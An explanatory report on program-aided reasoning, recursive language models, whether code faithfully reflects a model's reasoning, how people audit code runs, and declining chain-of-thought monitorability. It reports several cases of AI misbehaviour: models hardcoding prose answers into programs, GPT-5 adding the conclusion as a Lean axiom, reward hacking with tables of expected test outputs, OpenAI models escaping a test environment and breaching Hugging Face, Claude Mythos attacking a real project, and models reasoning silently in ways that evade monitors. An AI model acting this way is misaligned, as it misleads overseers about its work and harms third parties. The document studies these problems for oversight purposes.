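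In mathematics, the RLM scored 32.0 with hints on dividing up the problem. GPT-5.2 alone scored lower, but it reached 37.0 with similar hints and no RLM, so the hints helped and the RLM added nothing. In chess and logic, the hints made GPT-5.2 worse without the RLM, while the RLM did extremely well even without hints. Both subjects have exact rules that a program can apply.

### Can a model learn on short inputs and work on long ones?

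The same program can process 1,000 of the shop's messages or 10,000. With 10,000, the loop runs 200 times instead of 20, and each sub-call still gets 50 messages. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab built their paper around this property. They call a task "locally in-distribution" if every model call gets a familiar kind of input, even when the task as a whole is new. On such a task, a model should be able to learn a good program from short inputs and use it on much longer ones.

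They tested this with Qwen3-30B-A3B and short versions of six tasks. They trained the model with reinforcement learning, which for the RLM adjusted only the root's writing, not the replies to sub-calls. The tests used longer versions of the same tasks. Scores run from 0 to 1, and each entry shows the score before and after training:

| Task | Test inputs longer by | Reading directly | Code only | RLM |
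|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCRv2 | 64 times | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.56 | 0.02 → 0.88 |
| GraphWalks | 2 to 8 times | 0.08 → 0.08 | 0.14 → 0.84 | 0.30 → 0.98 |
| Ada-LEval | 16 times | 0.28 → 0.36 | 0.16 → 0.32 | 0.24 → 0.46 |
| LongBench Pro | 8 times | 0.30 → 0.37 | 0.11 → 0.28 | 0.26 → 0.40 |
| OOLONG | 8 times | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.14 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.60 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 4 times | 0.24 → 0.28 | 0.10 → 0.34 | 0.18 → 0.75 |

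The model that read directly improved on the short tasks during training, but little of this improvement carried over to the long ones. The RLM improved on all six. On MRCRv2, where a model must find particular passages hidden among similar ones, it had trained on inputs of at most 64,000 tokens and was tested on inputs of 2 to 4 million.

Code alone produced large gains on MRCRv2 and on GraphWalks, which involves following links through a network. An exact program can solve both tasks but not OOLONG, where training reduced the score with code alone from 0.14 to zero. The researchers chose the best version of each trained model, and some tests had only 20 to 50 examples, so small differences in the table mean little. The RLM's gains on OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs are too large to dismiss for these reasons.

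The benefit was much smaller on unfamiliar tasks. The researchers trained a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, on the same six short tasks and tested it as an RLM on eight harder collections of long documents. Its average score rose only from 46.1 to 48.5. It had learned to write programs that suited the training tasks but not always the new ones.

To get a larger improvement, the researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 to study example tasks related to each of the eight tests and find a program that would solve them. Claude then created artificial tasks that the same program could solve. In some of these tasks, the sub-calls returned prepared answers, which takes much less compute than running a model. The researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B on about 8,000 examples of a root writing such programs. The average rose to 58.5, and the share of runs with at least one sub-call rose from 43% to 97%.

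This shows that a model can learn to use sub-calls from artificial examples that are easy to produce. It is weaker evidence that the model would choose a good program for a new kind of task, because the training examples were designed with these eight tests in mind.

Before training, whether an RLM helped also depended on how strong the model was. Across the eight tests, Qwen3.8-27B averaged 30.5 when reading directly and 46.1 as an RLM, while the weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 22.6 to 15.3. An RLM needs a root model that can write reliable code and decide sensibly when to make sub-calls.

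One of the eight tests, OOLONG-Real, uses records of Dungeons & Dragons games instead of lists of questions. Qwen3.8-27B scored 20.7 on it when reading about 175,000 tokens directly, and 33.3 as an RLM. After the training on artificial tasks, it scored 43.2. So questions that depend on evidence spread through a whole document were still hard for this 2026 model, with or without sub-calls.

Some widely used products already include similar methods. According to Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex let a model start other model calls from inside a program.

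### When searching is enough

Belcak and colleagues used a simpler arrangement for their tests on long inputs, also published in November 2026. They stored the documents as text files and gave the model ordinary shell commands for searching and printing them. The model could see at most about 8,000 characters each time it printed part of a document. In most of the tests, the software kept the whole context below 16,000 tokens, using compaction if necessary. The model could not make sub-calls.

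The table compares this with placing the full documents in the context window. It shows the results at the 16,000-token limit, except for Needle in a Haystack, where the limit was 48,000.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.5, full input | Claude Opus 4.5, files | GPT 5.6 Sol, full input | GPT 5.6 Sol, files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| LOONG | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
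| AA-LCR | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| Needle in a Haystack | 60.0 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 |
| RULER | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |
| Counting-Stars | 98.5 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| BABILong | 67.1 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |

The first three tests use mostly real documents, such as financial reports, legal cases and research papers. The other four hide facts in a long text. Most of the big gains came from the hidden facts, which are easy to find with a search command. Claude Opus 4.5 gained partly because the RULER texts, at 256,000 or 500,000 tokens, were too long for its context window. On the real documents, GPT 5.6 Sol gained between 1.0 and 3.4 points.

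Reading from files was often much cheaper too. At normal prices, running all 1,600 LOONG questions with Claude Opus 4.5 cost about $1,368 with full inputs and $502 with files. But the cost of running LongBench v2 with GPT 5.6 Sol rose from $79 to $90. Belcak and colleagues also estimate savings of up to 233 times, but they assume that providers would charge less for calls with short contexts.

On LongBench v2 and LOONG, the amount of text in the model's working conversation hardly grew as the documents got longer. Belcak and colleagues conclude that the tasks needed little of the information in the documents, and that a long input therefore doesn't by itself require a long context.

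That conclusion is sound for the tasks they tested, but none of those tasks requires a judgement about almost every line, as OOLONG does. To sort the shop's 10,000 messages with this system, the model would have to print all 300,000 tokens into its own context. If it summarised its work every 12,000 tokens, it would need at least 25 summaries and would have to carry the running totals correctly from each to the next. It might well resort to keyword rules instead. An RLM keeps the totals in a variable and uses a fresh context for each batch.

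The RLM results still support the broader claim in the title of Belcak and colleagues' paper. No single model call has to process the whole input, even when a task depends on every line.

### An agent's own history as a long input

A long-running agent produces its own long input, because every action and result adds to its history. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saved this history in full instead of summarising it. After each action, it added the model's plan, the action and the result to a log file, which the model could search with code. Some logs grew to more than 100,000 lines.

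The method was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 small games whose rules the player has to discover. Giving coding agents the log raised their scores by an average of 18 percentage points across three leading models. The agents without the log could also write their own notes, so the gain came from having a complete record. In one game, Claude Fable 5 wrote a simulation of the rules, replayed every action in the log through it, and corrected its idea of the rules where the predicted boards differed from the real ones.

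The system used no sub-calls. Each board was a grid of symbols, so Python could compare two boards exactly without a model interpreting either.

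## Does the program find the answer or repeat one already reached in prose?

Most programs compute the answer themselves, although the model has often already worked out the same answer in prose. In a November 2026 study of scheduling and logic problems, about 9% of the programs that ran took some or all of their answer from the prose. When the answer in the prose was wrong, these programs nearly always gave a wrong result too.

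### What running a program guarantees

A model can reach an answer one way and write an explanation that describes another. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model got its answer. Chains of thought are often unfaithful. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) proposed a method they called "faithful-by-construction", in which a model translates the question into a program or another formal notation and software runs it to produce the answer.

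*Logic-LM* (2023) similarly claims that reasoning on logic problems is faithful as long as the model has formulated the problem correctly. *KG2Code* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has models answer questions by writing Python over a network of facts, and also argues that the answers stay faithful to those facts because Python carries out the steps.

Running a program guarantees that the output follows from the program, but it doesn't show how the model came to write that program. The five-line invoice program fully accounts for the 5316.0 it prints, and a program consisting only of `print(5316)` accounts for its output just as fully, even if the model did all the arithmetic in prose.

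A stricter definition of faithfulness doesn't remove the problem. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) set three requirements for a chain of thought: it must contain enough to determine the answer, it must include everything in the question that influenced the answer, and changing it must change the answer. They wrote these requirements for prose, but `print(5316)` would meet all of them. The number determines the output, the question can't affect the output in any other way, and a different number would give a different output. So the guarantee covers the step from program to output but doesn't cover the step from question to program.

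### How often models solve the problem first

In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) found that models asked for a program often solved the problem first. They read 160 reasoning traces (the prose a model writes before its program) from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. Fewer than half of DeepSeek-R1's traces and fewer than three quarters of Qwen3's were mainly about the code. In the others, the model searched for a solution in prose, and sometimes its program only printed that solution.

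The same group measured this on a larger scale a year later. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, collected 2,000 attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B. The problems came from four collections, with 100 from each:

- Calendar Scheduling asks for a meeting time that suits several people.
- Meeting Planning asks for a day's route around a city that meets as many friends as possible.
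- ZebraLogic has logic puzzles about who lives in which house.
- BlocksWorld asks for a series of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks.

GPT-OSS and Qwen attempted each problem twice. In one attempt, they wrote ordinary Python and had to design the search for a solution themselves. In the other, they only described the problem, in Z3 or PDDL, and existing software called a solver did the searching. DeepSeek attempted each problem once. The Python and Z3 prompts included an instruction to write a program that solved the problem "rather than solving it yourself in prose".

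Another model, Gemma 4, then marked every paragraph in which the model under study chose, tested or ruled out values for the answer. It would mark "Monday at 14:00 works", for example, but not a decision about how to store the calendars.

Of the 2,000 traces, 85% contained such paragraphs, which made up 24% of all reasoning tokens. In 77% of the traces, the paragraphs together gave a complete answer. Writing a program is supposed to save the model this work, which on Meeting Planning grew from 3,873 tokens per trace for the smallest third of problems to 10,971 for the largest third.

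In one case, GPT-OSS had to find a half-hour meeting time for Emily, Melissa and Frank. It worked out in prose that only 9:00 to 9:30 suited all three, then wrote a loop that tested start times one by one and found 9:00. Overall, when the prose contained a complete answer and the program computed its own, the two answers matched exactly 88% of the time.

The duplicated work had no clear effect on accuracy. Amonkar and colleagues compared attempts at the same problem and found that when the share of the trace spent on solving rose by ten percentage points, accuracy changed by 0.7 points, with a confidence interval from −1.1 to 2.2. Programs did crash more often when the trace contained no solving (25% against 12%), so working through a case by hand might help a model write code that runs.

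Models also solved problems by hand more often when writing Python than when writing Z3 or PDDL. The gap was widest on Meeting Planning, where a Python program has to search through possible orders of visits, while a Z3 program can leave that search to the solver. Perhaps models solve by hand when the search is awkward to program.

### Hardcoded, partly fixed and steered programs

In all, 1,791 of the programs ran and printed something. Of these, 1,628 worked independently, searching for an answer under the problem's own rules, and 163 inherited answers from the prose. To define the kinds of inheritance, Amonkar and colleagues use a small puzzle. Ann, Bob and Cy must sit in chairs 1 to 3, with Ann to the left of Bob and Cy not in chair 1. An independent program for it could look like this:

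```python
from itertools import permutations

for ann, bob, cy in permutations([1, 2, 3]):
    if ann < bob and cy != 1:
        print(ann, bob, cy)
        break
```

The loop tries the possible seatings of the three people one at a time and stops at the first that satisfies both rules. It prints `1 2 3`, which means Ann is in chair 1, Bob in chair 2 and Cy in chair 3.

The puzzle has one other solution, with Bob in chair 3 and Cy in chair 2. Suppose the model had already found that one in prose. It could carry the answer into the program in any of these ways:

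| Kind | What the program would look like | Programs in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | The whole program is `print(1, 3, 2)` | 47 |
| Partly fixed | It sets `ann = 1` and searches only for Bob's and Cy's chairs | 88 |
| Steered | It loops over `permutations([1, 3, 2])`, so it tries the prose answer first | 28 |

GPT-OSS wrote all 47 hardcoded programs in the study, and 40 of them were Python programs for Meeting Planning problems. One just printed a finished itinerary: wait at Nob Hill until 10:58, travel 17 minutes to the Presidio, and meet Robert from 11:15 to 1:15.

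Fixing part of a program in advance isn't always a mistake. PDDL can't express some of the numerical rules in BlocksWorld, so the model has to work out their implications beforehand. The PAL program for the refund question was also partly fixed, because Python couldn't have determined which messages were complaints.

A program counts as steered only if the prose shows that the model chose the search order or tie-breaking method so that the program would return the answer the model had already reached. The program still checks every rule, so it will reject that answer if it breaks one.

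### When the prose answer is wrong

Suppose the model mistakenly seats Ann in chair 2, Bob in chair 3 and Cy in chair 1 in its prose, but states both rules correctly in its code. The hardcoded program prints this illegal seating. A partly fixed program that sets `ann = 2` finds no seating, because Ann has to be in chair 1. The steered program tries the illegal seating, rejects it and then finds a legal one. The mistake doesn't affect the independent program.

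The study's results follow this pattern, although the numbers are small:

| Kind | Cases with a wrong prose answer | Programs that were right anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | 19 | 0 |
| Partly fixed | 13 | 1 |
| Steered | 2 | 2 |
| Independent | 84 | 27 |

Hardcoded programs never recovered, which is true almost by definition because they print the prose answer. More surprisingly, independent programs recovered in only 32% of cases, and 37 of the 84 printed the same wrong answer as the prose.

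A likely reason is that the model misunderstood the problem before it started either one. If it read "left of" as "right of", both the prose and a program that tested `ann > bob` would seat Ann on the wrong side of Bob. Such misreadings are common. In the 2025 study, Amonkar and colleagues checked programs that ran but handled the problem wrongly. In Qwen3's programs, 95% of the errors they found were incorrectly stated rules, such as a meeting time of 9:16 instead of 9:18. Gemma may also have missed some subtler forms of inheritance. Either way, agreement between a model's prose and its program is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who worked separately.

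Developers usually test program-aided reasoning by comparing the output with the correct answer, but a high score doesn't show whether the program computed that answer or repeated one already reached in prose. When the prose answer was right, all 26 hardcoded programs gave the correct answer, and every kind of program was right at least 93% of the time.

This matters most when nobody has the correct answer to compare with. A user may trust a program's output because a computer produced it, even if the program only prints an answer the model had already reached in prose. For a seating plan or an itinerary, the user can check the answer against the rules, and such a check would have caught all 19 wrong hardcoded answers. But the only way to check a total over thousands of invoices is to add them up again. Some systems look for hardcoded answers directly. PIPS, for example, has a second model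 search the code for them.

### How far the figures can be trusted

The human checks of Gemma's labels were small. One researcher labelled 110 paragraphs without seeing Gemma's labels and agreed with it on 103. The checks on the kinds of program covered 60 examples. For 20 of them the comparison was with another model's labels, and for the other 40 the human had already seen Gemma's evidence. The human disagreed with Gemma on two of those 40, both of which Gemma had wrongly labelled as inherited. There were only 163 inherited programs, so a few such mistakes would noticeably change the figures.

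The problems were also synthetic, with exact rules, and each model attempted each problem only once per setting. All three models were openly available, because the companies behind Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini release at most a summary of their models' reasoning.

The method also relies on the model writing down its work. If a model reached an answer without writing any steps, the trace would not show it. The prose can also be misleading, as in a failure that Jia and colleagues try to train out of models that repair faulty code. A model is rewarded when its code passes a set of visible tests, so it can pass by writing a table of the expected outputs while its prose describes an ordinary search for the bug.

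Formal proofs provide some evidence about a closed model. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems written in English. The models had to translate the premises into axioms in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and then prove or disprove a conclusion. Lean checks that a proof follows from the axioms, but it doesn't check whether the axioms match the English. A model could therefore list the conclusion as an axiom and "prove" it in one line, much like a program that prints a hardcoded answer.

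When the models wrote the axioms and the proof together, Kim and colleagues found no sign that they systematically forced proofs. Even when the prompt demanded a particular answer, the models usually reported failure instead. But when the models had to settle the axioms first and write the proof in a later step, GPT-5 added new axioms in 107 of 909 runs. Of the 105 additions that the researchers analysed, 59 were the conclusion itself. GPT-5 tended to add axioms after earlier attempts at a proof had failed. In one case it completed a proof with an added axiom but still answered "Uncertain", because it had identified the axiom as illegitimate.

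DeepSeek-R1 almost never added axioms at the later step. Its errors came from translating the premises wrongly at the start, so comparing the two steps couldn't reveal them. *Know Your Limits* (2026) describes a related problem with legal texts, in which a translation into logic added rules about permissions and return obligations that weren't in the original premise. A solver would treat those rules as given and reason from them without error.

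### Warnings, batches and placeholders

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to solve the problem in prose. Amonkar and colleagues tried two such instructions, each with an example of what to avoid. The average share of a trace devoted to solving the problem fell from 20% to roughly 15%, and accuracy stayed the same. Nearly all of DeepSeek's and Qwen's traces still contained some problem-solving.

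The warnings worked better against fully hardcoded programs than against partly hardcoded ones. On Meeting Planning, GPT-OSS's fully hardcoded programs fell from 40 to 0 with the first warning and to 1 with the second. Its partly hardcoded programs rose from 11 to 15 with the first warning and fell to 7 with the second. Some programs now calculated the times properly but still visited friends in an order the model had chosen in prose.

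The researchers also put five problems in one prompt and asked for five programs, hoping that the model would design its approach once instead of solving each problem in prose. The model used 62% fewer tokens per problem on solving in prose, but all other reasoning shrank by nearly as much. Accuracy fell by about 6 percentage points overall and by 15 to 26 points on ZebraLogic.

Hiding the values from the model worked far better. The researchers replaced every name, day, time and duration with a placeholder, so a prompt might include a meeting for Person2 from T3 to T2. They shuffled the placeholders' numbers, so T3 could be earlier than T2. The program received the real values only when it ran, so the model could write a rule for finding a free half-hour but couldn't know which half-hour was free.

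Placeholders cut solving by 97%, from 2,820 tokens per problem to 78, compared with 32% and 18% for the two warnings on the same problems. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points (confidence interval −0.5 to 5.9), so there was no sign of a loss. The largest gain was on Meeting Planning in Python, where GPT-OSS rose from 66% to 82%. Placeholders fixed 28 of those problems, and the original program had inherited its answer in 13 of the 28.

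With placeholders, GPT-OSS wrote 31% less reasoning, but Qwen wrote 54% more. In the longest of the Qwen traces that the researchers read, the extra text was about making the program handle values hidden from the model, such as a meeting end time of 24:00.

Placeholders suit only some problems. They were used with two models on Calendar Scheduling and Meeting Planning, where the values are easy to separate from the rules. In the refund question, a model that wrote the program without seeing the messages couldn't judge whether "Lovely. It broke on day two" was a complaint, so the program would need to call a model when it ran, as in Chain of Code.

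### Does a long input have the same effect?

Context offloading resembles the placeholder method because the root of a recursive language model writes its first code before it has read more than a few words of the input, so it has no total to copy into the program. This suggests that inherited answers should be less common on long inputs, but Amonkar and colleagues tested only problems short enough for the model to read in full.

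The protection is probably weaker than with placeholders, because the root can print parts of the input and read them. In the November 2026 version by Zhang and colleagues, the root could see up to 20,000 characters of output from each piece of code. That is less than 2% of the text in the shop's messages. But an input of 15,000 characters would fit in a single printout, and the root could then solve the problem in prose.

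The root model can also write the final answer itself. The original system by Zhang and colleagues had one command for returning a variable and another for returning text the model had typed. The later version collects the answer from a variable, but the model can still type an answer into that variable. In the failed OOLONG-Pairs run, Qwen3-Coder typed its wrong answer itself.

Sub-calls routinely bring in answers reached in prose, such as the labels in the refund count. They can also ignore the input. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an attempt to reproduce the original results, describes sub-calls that led the model to supply mathematical and physical constants from memory instead of searching the text it had received. Keeping the input out of the model's view does not prevent it from answering from memory.

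Keeping the data in a separate variable, though, makes it easy to rerun the program on altered data. If someone deleted every refund message and reran the count, the total should fall to about the number of remaining messages that the sub-calls mislabel as refunds. A program with the answer typed into it would print the same total.

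## Is a program easier for people to read and check than prose?

A program is usually easier to check than prose because people can rerun and test it, but it isn't clearly easier to read. Many people can't read code at all, and in one experiment, students looking for mistakes in maths solutions did about as well with code as with prose in a similar layout.

Legibility is how easily a person can follow written reasoning. Auditability is how well someone can later establish, from the record, what a system did and whether it was right. A paragraph explaining a total of $5,316 may be easy to follow, but an auditor can do little with it if nobody kept the invoices. Anyone who has the invoices can run and test a program, even if it is hard to follow because it is full of variables called `x7` and `q2`.

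### Exact, short and easy to misread

A reader of the rule "10% off large orders" can't tell which orders count as large. With the condition `amount > 500`, it is clear that an order of exactly $500 doesn't qualify. Code is also short, and it stays the same length however many invoices it processes. This helps readers because people can keep only about four things in mind at once.

With so few characters, each one matters more. The program that counted refund requests among the shop's 10,000 messages ended with this line:

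```python
answer = labels.count("refund")
```

Python counts only the labels that match "refund" exactly, but most readers would take the line to mean "count the messages about refunds". If a sub-call wrote "Refund" with a capital letter, or put a full stop after the word, Python wouldn't count that label. The program would still report 10,000 labels and no error, but the refund count would be too low. A reader who only translates the line into English will miss the mistake, because the translation leaves out the exact match.

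### Students checking maths solutions

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 125 American undergraduates could spot errors in solutions to GSM8K word problems. Each student judged ten solutions and named the faulty step in any that seemed wrong. Nine of the ten contained a planted error, each of a different type, such as an arithmetic mistake, a missing step or a wrong unit conversion.

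The researchers randomly gave each student one of four formats. One was plain prose. The other three showed the solution as prose, a diagram or pseudo-code, which looks like a program but can't be run on a computer. These three also had coloured variables, a summary of the problem and buttons for moving through the solution.

| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step found | Seconds per solution |
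|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prose | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive prose | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats beat plain prose on accuracy. Interactive pseudo-code and interactive prose shared most of their aids, so comparing those two is the fairest test of code against prose. Pseudo-code was only 1.9 percentage points ahead at judging solutions, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Most of the improvement over plain prose therefore seems to come from the layout.

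The share of solutions that students judged correctly is an odd measure, since a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any of the groups. Finding the faulty step is a better test. The paper also gives the same test statistic for accuracy, finding the faulty step, and time, which is probably a copying mistake.

The experiment also leaves out one of code's main advantages, which is that the interpreter does the arithmetic. Some of the planted errors were arithmetic mistakes that an interpreter would have prevented. Someone reading a program that has been run can ignore that kind of error and concentrate on the plan. The solutions were only four to seven steps long, so the results provide little evidence about solutions that would take many pages of prose.

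### Analysts checking a model's code

Professional analysts face a harder task, because they have to compare the code with both the question and the data. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 analysts at a large software company do this. The analyses came from OpenAI's Code Interpreter, and most contained a real mistake it had made. The analysts could see its explanation in English, its code and comments, and tables of the data at each stage. They thought aloud as they worked, but couldn't ask Code Interpreter further questions.

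One task concerned an online seller who wants to know how many items bought in November came back. The seller means different products, but the assistant counted units. In code, the two readings might differ by a single line:

```python
returned["quantity"].sum()   # units returned
returned["sku"].nunique()    # different products returned
```

In the researchers' version of this example, the first reading gives 5 and the second gives 2. Both lines are clear and run without error, so a reader can find the mistake only by checking them against what the seller wanted to know.

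A reader can even pick up the assistant's misunderstanding from its code. One analyst looked through the original orders, then worked out from the assistant's explanation and code what the result should look like. The result matched, so the analyst wrongly accepted it.

Other mistakes were visible only in the data. For a question about the top-rated Nivea products, the assistant left out a brand listed separately as "Nivea Men". Someone who didn't know that the second brand existed couldn't have spotted this from the code. One analyst found it by looking through the table. In another task, an analyst noticed that *Jurassic World* had appeared in a list of Bollywood films.

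The analysts started with the assistant's procedure in 41 of their 52 checks, but often turned to the data once something looked wrong. They went on to examine mainly the data on 17 of the 31 occasions when they had noticed a possible problem but not yet confirmed an error.

In 39 of the 52 checks, the analysis was faulty. The analysts noticed a possible problem in 34 checks, but the analysis was correct in at least two of those, so at least seven faulty analyses passed without a recorded concern.

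Thirteen of the 22 knew at most the basics of programming. One analyst who had never used Python planned the steps in SQL, a language for querying databases, and compared that plan with the assistant's explanation and comments. But six said they were less confident because they didn't fully understand the code, and two of those preferred the English explanation.

Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *What It Wants Me To Say*, describe an "abstraction gap" between models that generate code and end-user programmers, who program only as a means to some other job. An explanation in English prose can help these programmers. But like a comment, it can describe a step that the code doesn't carry out, so someone who reads only the explanation hasn't checked the program.

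Every analyst in Gu and colleagues' study had both code and prose, so the study shows how people check code but not whether they would have done better with prose. Zhou and colleagues compared the two, but used code that never ran. Neither study had people check the same answer once as prose and once as an executed program.

### What people can do with a record of code runs

A useful record contains the input, the code, the output and the version of any software the code relied on. With those, an auditor doesn't have to rely on reading. The invoice program allows at least four kinds of check:

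| Check | With the invoice program | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Run it again | It prints 5316.0 | This program and these amounts do produce the reported total |
| Try a case with a known answer | Invoices of $500 and $600 should come to $1,040 | Whether the discount and the cutoff are right |
| Change one line | With `>=` in place of `>`, it prints 5266.0 | $50 of the total depends on how the shop treats an invoice of exactly $500 |
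| Trace the total to its rows | Print each amount next to what the customer owes | Which invoices make up the total, and whether any amount differs from the original |

Prose allows only weaker versions of these checks. An auditor can redo the arithmetic by hand, which is slow, or ask the model again, which produces new reasoning without testing the old. If the auditor changes one sentence, the later sentences stay as they were.

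Sub-calls make a run harder to repeat. Python counts the same labels the same way every time, but a model might label a message differently the second time. The record therefore has to include every reply so that an auditor can repeat the count exactly. Repeating the sub-calls tests only whether the model is consistent.

Tracing also depends on how the program stores its results. The refund program kept 10,000 messages in one list and 10,000 labels in another. Suppose one sub-call skipped a message and returned 49 labels, and a later one returned 51. The program would still print 10000, but many of the labels in between would be paired with the wrong message. The total might hardly change, yet an auditor comparing messages with labels would find many apparent errors. Storing each message's number with its label avoids this.

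People can also use an old record for new purposes, such as testing a monitoring system. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through a new monitoring system, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. This test was easier than a new incident would be, because OpenAI built the system knowing what had happened.

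### Auditing 10,000 labels

Suppose the shop's manager wants to know whether to trust the refund count. The manager has to read the counting code only once, because the same few lines handled every message. Adding the line `print(set(labels))` would list every distinct label and reveal whether any were written as "Refund" with a capital letter.

The labels need a different kind of check. A model judged each message separately, and the code can't show whether those judgements were right, so somebody has to read messages. Reading all 10,000 at 20 seconds each would take about 56 hours, so the manager reads a random sample of 200, which takes a little over an hour.

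Suppose all 200 labels in the sample turn out to be right. If a fraction *p* of all the labels is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of *n* is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, a sample of 200 would contain no errors 13% of the time, so the manager can't rule out that rate. With a rate of 2%, it would happen less than 2% of the time.

The usual practice is to find the error rate at which a clean sample would have a 5% chance:

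*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

For 200 messages this gives 1.49%. The manager can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1.5% of the labels, or 150 of the 10,000, are wrong. Larger samples give a lower limit:

| Messages checked, all correct | Highest plausible error rate | Wrong labels among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 300 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 150 |
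| 600 | 0.5% | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |

If four of the 200 labels were wrong, the best estimate of the error rate would be 2%, and the limit would rise to about 4.5%.

A count can be badly wrong even when the error rate is low. In the earlier example with 200 real refund messages, the program counted 392, of which 196 were mislabelled, although only 2% of all labels were wrong. A random sample of 200 of all the labels would contain about four errors, so the manager might well accept the count.

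Sampling the two groups separately solves most of this problem. In a sample of 200 of the 392 messages labelled as refunds, about 100 would be wrong, so the manager would learn that only about half of the 392 were real refunds. The other 9,608 messages include just four missed refunds, so a sample of 200 would probably contain none. Finding none would put the upper limit on the share missed at 1.5%, or about 143 refunds. The true number of refunds would then probably be between about 200 and 340.

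This is still a wide range. Reading 1,000 of the 9,608 would take five and a half hours. If that turned up no missed refunds, the limit would fall from 143 to about 29.

The calculation assumes that the person checking is always right. If the manager overlooks one wrong label in five, a sample of 200 with no errors found supports an upper limit of 1.9% on the error rate instead of 1.5%. Labelling each message before looking at the model's answer helps, because the answer may influence the manager's judgement. Some messages will be ambiguous, and a clearer definition of a refund request will help with those more than a bigger sample.

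### What the record leaves out

A program shows the procedure a model used but not why the model chose it. When the assistant added up units for the online seller, its code would have looked the same whether it had considered counting products and decided against it or had never noticed the second meaning.

A finished program also doesn't show earlier attempts. Suppose someone asks whether large orders lead to more complaints, and a model tries five definitions of "large" before reporting the one with the most striking result. The final program correctly calculates the result for that definition, and running it again will produce the same figure. A log of every run would show the other four definitions and make the result look much less impressive. But if the model rejected some of them before running any code, even a complete log wouldn't include them.

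The judgements made inside sub-calls are similarly hidden. The record can show that a model received the toaster message and returned "fault", but not which words led to that answer. The program could prompt each sub-call for a reason, but the reason would be more prose and might not reflect how the model reached its answer. The code also doesn't show whether the data are genuine, since a program runs the same way on figures that an agent made up.

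A model's reasons matter most when it does something harmful. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* describes tests in July 2026 in which Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, attacked a real open-source software project it had mistaken for part of the exercise. A log of commands would show the attack, but the written reasoning also showed that the model had ruled out one method because it would cause real harm, and had gone back and forth about whether it was in a simulation. It eventually wrote that "the consequences are genuine" and carried on. An investigator who had only the commands might conclude that the model never realised the target was real.

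### Written reasoning is becoming less informative

So far, people have looked for a model's reasons for acting mainly in the prose it writes beforehand. Reading this prose is part of what researchers call monitorability. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

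Prose can add a lot to a record of actions. In an example from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. In the *Monitoring Monitorability* tests, monitors that read chains of thought did better than those that saw only actions, and longer chains were usually easier to monitor.

But models increasingly work without writing much down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening. According to the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), some are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

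One of the tests measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve without written steps. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models tested could only solve problems estimated to take such a student up to about six minutes.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) used two indirect measures to study what affects monitorability. The first was how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, which improved as the underlying model got better at predicting text and with some changes to the model's architecture. The second was how well a model can control what appears in its chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could both increase this control.

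OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. But a model's ability to reason silently or control its chain of thought doesn't prove that it intends to deceive. The Russian business magazine Инк notes that, in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at avoiding detection.

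At least one product already shows this change. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6 Astra often writes shorter chains of thought that leave out or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. More of the model's chains of thought are also empty or nearly empty.

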